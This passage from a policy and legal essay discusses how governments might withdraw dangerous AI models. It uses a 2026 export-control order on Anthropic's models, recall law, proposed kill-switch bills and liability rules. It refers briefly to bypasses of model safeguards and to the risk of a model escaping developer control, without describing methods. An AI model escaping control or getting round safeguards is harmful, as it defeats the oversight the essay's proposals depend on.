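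The government did have some reason for its fear. Anthropic had warned about what Mythos could do, and it conceded that someone would probably find a broad bypass eventually. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, argued that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". A neutral expert could have checked Anthropic's claim about GPT-5.5 in a day or two, but no independent body ruled on the evidence. Anthropic's technical staff instead negotiated almost daily with officials from the government that had issued the order.

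On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. He could therefore reimpose them even if Anthropic kept its commitments.

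### Was export law the right tool?

Commerce often sends a company a private letter requiring a license for particular exports, such as chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that this letter was broader than earlier ones because it covered every foreign national in the world.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. The law firm found that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for using the military intelligence rule, but it found no precedent for using that rule to require licenses worldwide. It also doubted that letting someone use a model over the internet counts as an export.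 Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software generally does not, as long as no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power in June, though legislators also write bills to settle doubts about existing powers.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. That argument matters because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which businesses usually challenge a federal agency's reasoning.

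Under that law, a court can make an agency connect its evidence to the breadth of its order, but the agency may then reach the same result with better reasons. *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (2010) is an example. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded and killed eleven workers, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium because Salazar had not explained why the failure of one rig justified stopping all the others. Three weeks later, Salazar issued a new moratorium with a fuller explanation, and he lifted it in October.

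Feldman's question would also have been fair to ask about the Anthropic order. Commerce would have had to explain why a narrow bypass of one model justified cutting off every foreigner, including those in allied countries, while comparable models stayed available.

### How a product gets back on the market

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is a better example of how to end a halt. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft on March 13, 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people. It explained publicly that satellite data and evidence from the wreckage pointed to similarities between the crashes. In August 2020 it proposed conditions for the plane's return and invited comments. When it lifted the order that November, it required new flight-control software, changes to the wiring, a test of the sensors that measure the angle of the wing to the airflow, and new pilot training.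 These requirements were specific enough for airlines to follow and inspectors to check.

The June commitments were much vaguer. A promise to cooperate on protocols provided no way to check whether Fable 5 was safer on July 1 than on June 12. A regulator could instead give the developer a set of bypass attempts that the model must resist, and keep the details confidential so attackers could not use them.

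The FAA had advantages that an AI regulator would lack. Airliners must meet detailed design standards before they can fly, so the FAA could check the repaired plane against them. The FAA could also take 20 months, but in that time newer models would probably have replaced a suspended AI model. An AI regulator would have to set its conditions within days for them to be of much use.

### Agency first or court first?

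A law on AI withdrawal could let an agency halt a model and have a court review the order later, or it could make the agency persuade a court first. This choice matters less than how long the first decision takes. The model in the earlier hypothetical causes an average of 100 deaths a year. At that rate, the expected toll would be 350 deaths during a three-and-a-half-year wait for a hearing, as in the Amazon case, and about three during a ten-day wait for a judge. The ten days would matter much more if someone had just published a bypass, because the danger would then be far above its yearly average.

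The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), Lieu's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, gives a developer 48 hours to ask for reconsideration after the Secretary of Homeland Security orders a restriction or shutdown. The order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and a failure to answer apparently counts as a refusal. The developer can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue. Disobeying the order could bring a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

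These deadlines resemble those of the mining law in *Hodel*, but the bill has no equivalent of the 30-day limit. The official who issued the order would decide whether to reconsider it, and the bill sets no deadline for the court. The bill also might not have covered the Fable 5 bypass, because its definition of an incident excludes events during structured testing.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would require the Commerce Department to go to a federal court before blocking a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The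 court would not defer to the department's judgment and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

Safety advocates attacked the draft. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that it might make dangerous models harder to stop. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving a model available. The omission could matter in a close case, though a judge who had just found an imminent risk of mass death would hardly ignore that harm. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI criticized the lack of licensing for the independent evaluators who would check the models. He expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits, which would leave the government with poor evidence to take to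 court.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that a power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, but that the bar for using it should not be so high that the government never does. He compared the design to the emergency powers in workplace safety law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that a mistake with frontier AI might be irreversible, so the government should take the model down first and argue afterwards. He pointed out that officials can get a restraining order under the workplace law without notifying the employer.

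Such an order lasts at most five days, so the workplace law combines speed with early review by a judge. A court-first AI law could do the same if it let the judge act on preliminary evidence and hear the developer within a week. The draft's high standard of proof is therefore a bigger obstacle to quick action than its use of a court. An agency-first law could achieve a similar result by making the agency's order lapse after a few days unless a judge extended it.

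It is also unclear whether the draft would have prevented the June order. Stanciuc reports that the draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model, but Cimino said it does not replace export controls. If Cimino is right, the government could avoid the court by sending another letter like Lutnick's.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Anthropic had promised to rewrite the parts of its draft that override state laws. The AI Kill Switch Act was in committee, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. The main bill before Congress had been the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Representative Lori Trahan among its cosponsors. Trahan had revised it by December. By then there were also two competing proposals, a draft SAFE AI Act in the House and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act.

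According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If the government could suspend that approval, it could halt a model much as California halted Cruise's taxis.

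## Who pays for a withdrawal, and does it remove the danger?

When an agency or a court halts a product, recall law usually makes the manufacturer pay. This is partly a safety measure, because an owner who has to pay for a repair may keep using the dangerous product without fixing it.

### The maker's bill

Congress's first vehicle safety law, in 1966, required manufacturers to tell owners about a defect but not to repair it free. *Product Recalls* (Schwartz and Adler, 1984) describes how General Motors refused to pay for a $200 heater repair on more than 625,000 Corvairs. Only 7.6 percent of the owners brought their cars in. Cost was one reason, but many of the cars were also worth less than $500 by then, and GM's letter denied that they were defective. Still, the case helped persuade Congress to make the remedy free in 1974.

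A vehicle manufacturer can choose whether to repair the vehicle, replace it or refund the price minus depreciation. The remedy must be free unless the first buyer bought the vehicle more than 15 years before the recall notice. For household products, the CPSC chooses the remedy, and it can reduce a refund if the consumer has had the product for a year or more. The company must also cover consumers' reasonable expenses in claiming the remedy, and the CPSC can make a manufacturer reimburse shops that helped carry out the recall.

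The EU's General Product Safety Regulation is more generous. A company must normally let consumers choose between at least two of the three remedies, and any refund must be at least the price they paid. The company can offer only one remedy if the others are impossible or disproportionately expensive.

When GM agreed in November 2020 to replace Takata air bags in about 7 million trucks and SUVs, it estimated the cost at $1.2 billion, or about $170 a vehicle. Takata had made the inflators, but it had filed for bankruptcy in 2017, so the carmakers had little hope of recovering most of what they spent. A company that builds a product on someone else's AI model could end up in GM's position, with its own customers to look after and a supplier that cannot pay.

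Under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, an authority that suspends the sale of goods must compensate their owner if the goods broke no safety rule and the owner was not at fault. The 2005 regulations have a similar rule for seized goods. Neither provision deals with the cost of retrieving products from buyers. American companies have less protection. In 1989, the FDA kept Chilean fruit off the market after its laboratory reported cyanide in two grapes. Growers and importers sued, arguing that the laboratory had botched the tests, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1995 that the government was immune because the decision was a policy judgment.

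A right to compensation would make officials more careful about withdrawing an AI model. It might make them too careful, because a few weeks' revenue from a leading model could exceed an agency's annual budget. A law could limit that risk by capping the payment, or by requiring one only when the agency had no reasonable basis for its order.

The usual recall remedies would do little for an AI model's business customers. Suppose a small firm pays $2,000 a month for a model that runs its customer service, and the government withdraws the model for 18 days. A refund for those days would be about $1,200, but the firm might lose $50,000 in sales. Recall law was designed for consumers who buy physical products, and it generally leaves a business to recover lost sales through its contract with the supplier, if the contract allows it.

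### Compensation after an injury

A refund also does not help someone the product has already injured. In the EU, injured people can claim compensation under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which creates no recall power. Manufacturers are liable regardless of fault (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, 2025). The directive covers AI systems and software that companies provide as an online service (Pliauskaite, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, 2024). Someone injured by a hosted model can therefore have a claim even if the EU's recall rules for consumer goods do not cover the model.

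Under the older rules, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that the defect did not exist when it put the product on the market. That defense no longer works if the defect came from a software update within the manufacturer's control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. An AI developer that weakened a model's safeguards in an update could not defend itself by showing that the original version was safe.

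Courts can also consider a recall when deciding whether a product was defective. The Commission's 2022 draft, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, listed safety interventions by regulators and companies among the relevant circumstances, and the final text mentions recalls explicitly. This helps injured people, but it could discourage companies from recalling products voluntarily. US federal courts generally refuse to treat a later safety measure as proof of a defect, to avoid discouraging companies from taking one.

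Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* says the new rules apply to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026, a date the EU set by correcting the original text. Member states had until December 9 to write the rules into national law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only about a third had published draft bills by June. The delay matters because an injured person normally cannot sue a company directly under an EU directive. CMS's *Transposition Time* adds that Northern Ireland must also implement the directive.

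In the United States, by contrast, the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, recognizes no general duty to recall a product. Under section 11, a company is liable only if it fails to act reasonably in carrying out a recall that the government ordered or the company began voluntarily. The Restatement's reasoning is that manufacturers would face "incalculable costs" if every safety improvement obliged them to recall older products, and that agencies are better than courts at judging the consequences of a recall. Bexis, a lawyer who blogs in defense of drug and device makers, collects decisions from dozens of states that reject claims over a failure to recall.

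Someone injured by an AI model in May could not win under section 11 just by proving that the developer should have withdrawn it in April. They could still argue that the model was defective when the developer released it, or that the developer failed to warn them. The rule also fits hosted models badly, because a carmaker that doesn't recall a car has already sold it, while the developer of a hosted model supplies it again every time someone uses it. A court could reasonably treat each use after the developer learned of the danger as a new supply of a defective product.

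That assumes a court accepts that a model is a product. Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, reports in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that two California courts disagreed over whether social media platforms were products. Sharkey thinks courts should focus on whether a company mass-produces something that could cause widespread harm, rather than on whether it is tangible.

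She would combine liability with safety checks before release, as the United States does for medicines. The FDA reviews a drug before it goes on sale, but some dangers appear only when a much larger and more varied group of people takes it. The threat of lawsuits gives the manufacturer a reason to look for and report those dangers, and the FDA can then change its requirements. She would place liability on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. This may be the developer even if another company added the dangerous part, because the developer often knows more about the risk.

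Her argument is convincing for injuries that happen often enough to produce lawsuits. It is weaker for a rare disaster, because a company cannot pay more than it has. The earlier hypothetical model had a 1 percent chance each year of causing 10,000 deaths. If courts awarded $10 million for each death, a disaster would cost $100 billion, so the average cost would be $1 billion a year. But a developer worth $20 billion could lose only that much, so its own average cost would be $200 million a year. It would have no financial reason to spend $300 million a year on a safeguard that removed the danger. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but a government would still want the power to stop the model.

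Some advocates want to connect liability more closely to withdrawal. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for US states, would define frontier models as products. A court deciding whether a model was defective would consider how well its safeguards resisted bypasses and whether the developer had a process for updating or withdrawing it. The bill would not give any agency the power to order a withdrawal.

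### Users who did nothing wrong

Withdrawing a model would leave many people worse off even if the developer paid for everything recall law requires. A model that helps a criminal write ransomware may also transcribe notes for a clinic and answer questions for a bank's customers. Christina Lee objects to destroying models partly because users like these would lose them. According to Kaminski's Jotwell review, Lee also objects that destroying a model may barely affect the party at fault, which could be a different company in the supply chain.

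Ordinary recalls also hurt innocent people, such as drivers with Takata air bags, but the Takata recall protected those drivers. The clinic in the example would lose a useful tool to protect strangers from ransomware, which makes its loss harder to justify unless the danger is serious. Lee accepts that destroying a model may be justified if the potential harm is great enough, but she expects this to be uncommon.

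*The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend 2025) proposes a way to weigh such losses in cases about illegally obtained data. A judge would first estimate roughly how much of the model's value came from that data. Deletion would usually be appropriate if most of the value did, but a single John Irving novel would account for very little of the value of a model like GPT-4. The judge would then consider whether the developer knowingly broke the law, and compare the harm of keeping the model with the harm of deleting it, including harm to businesses that depend on it and to scientific or medical work. Finally, the judge would ask whether a milder remedy, such as a filter or further training, would be enough. Kaminski doubts the first step, because one attraction of deletion is that nobody has to put a price on anything.

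Comparing harms and looking for a milder remedy would also help in deciding whether to withdraw a dangerous model. But Wilf-Townsend warns that a determined user may still be able to get the forbidden output despite filters and further training. This is a serious weakness when the reason for acting is that someone has already bypassed a filter.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic shows how hard these losses are to measure. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook who now works at an AI security startup, organized the open letter from security experts. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian, chief technology officer at Mozilla, summarizes their complaint that the shutdown took tools away from defenders without removing the risk. Mozilla's Firefox team had fixed 271 bugs in a single release after an earlier version of Mythos found them.

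The experts' two main claims are in tension. They argued that attackers could get similar help from other models, but if so, defenders could have used those models too. Krikorian's figures also suggest that finding bugs was not the main bottleneck. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 bugs to open-source projects, which had patched only 97. An interruption of less than three weeks may therefore have done limited damage to those projects, although some defenders probably lost a better tool than any available substitute.

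The timing also limited the damage. In the interview *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026), Stamos said that companies had not had time to build essential systems around Fable 5. He expected that withdrawing Claude Opus 4.8, an older and widely used Anthropic model, would cause serious outages worldwide. Most companies had no way to switch to another model automatically, and those that did had often not tested how their systems would behave after the switch.

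FDA law offers a way to limit such losses. The agency cannot order the recall of a medical device from hospitals if removing it would create a greater health risk than leaving it there. It also cannot order a recall from individual patients, who must get a warning instead. An AI law could likewise let hospitals, utilities and software maintainers keep using a withdrawn model if losing it would be more dangerous, provided the developer could verify who they were and monitor what they did. Lutnick allowed something similar when he restored Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, but only after they had gone two weeks without it.

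A notice period would give other users time to find a replacement, but attackers would also learn how long they had left to exploit the model. Notice is therefore better suited to a danger that grows slowly than to one that comes from a newly published bypass. After such a bypass, the developer could block the riskiest uses immediately and give everyone else a few days before ending access altogether. Companies that rely on a model for essential work could reduce their losses by testing a backup in advance.

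### How much of the danger goes away

A recall removes a danger only if the product is fixed or taken out of use. Schwartz and Adler found that making car repairs free was not enough to ensure this. When Congress passed the 1974 law requiring free repairs, an average of about 75 percent of owners responded to recalls, but from 1975 to 1979 the average was about 50 percent. Owners still had to hear about the recall, take it seriously and find time to visit a dealer.

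The Takata recalls did better, but they took much longer. By April 2024, more than 15 years after Honda's first recall, dealers had replaced about 88 percent of the recalled air bags in the United States. Roughly 8 million remained, though some were probably in cars that had already been scrapped. Tesla's Autosteer update reached 98.8 percent in two years because most owners did not have to take their cars anywhere.

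A developer can withdraw a hosted model even more thoroughly, since it can cut off every user without them having to do anything. It may need help from its business partners. Amazon, for example, runs Anthropic's models in its own data centers, so an order has to cover cloud providers as well as the developer. The model still exists after a withdrawal, and someone could steal it. Any attack code it has already written stays with whoever asked for it.

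Users may also move to a model that is harder to withdraw. Stamos cited Niels Provos, a former Google security engineer, who advised companies to keep an open-weight model as a backup because they could no longer rely on American providers. Within days of the June order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Stamos described as almost as good as Opus 4.8 at many coding tasks. If enough companies followed Provos's advice, a government that withdrew hosted models too readily would lose some control over AI.

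### Copies nobody can call back

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot switch off their copies. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of Meta's Llama models, of which other people hold millions of copies. Courts can usually bind only the parties to a case, so an order for Meta to delete Llama would not require anyone else to delete it. A legislature could make it illegal to keep a copy, but the police would struggle to find copies on private computers.

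An order could still stop further distribution by requiring the developer to take down its download page and websites that share models to remove their copies. This would work best in the first hours after release, before many people had downloaded the model. Later, someone could upload it again under another name or with small changes, and websites in other countries could ignore the order. An American ban on sharing the model would probably also face a free-speech challenge, because a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

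Hosting services may be a more useful target. According to Stamos, GLM-5.2 is too large to run on ordinary home equipment, but many companies can run it cheaply for their customers. A government could order hosts in its territory to stop, which would cut off users who have neither the equipment nor the skill to run the model themselves. The Future of Life Institute's bill would classify these hosts as distributors and could make them share liability for harm, giving them a financial reason to drop a dangerous model even without an order. Neither measure would stop a foreign intelligence service with its own data center, or anyone using a model small enough for a laptop.

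According to Wilf-Townsend, a court could refuse a deletion order that would achieve little, or it could decide that a developer should not benefit from having spread the model so widely. A court that took the second view could order the developer to stop offering the model and pay damages to the people it harmed, even though other copies would remain in use.
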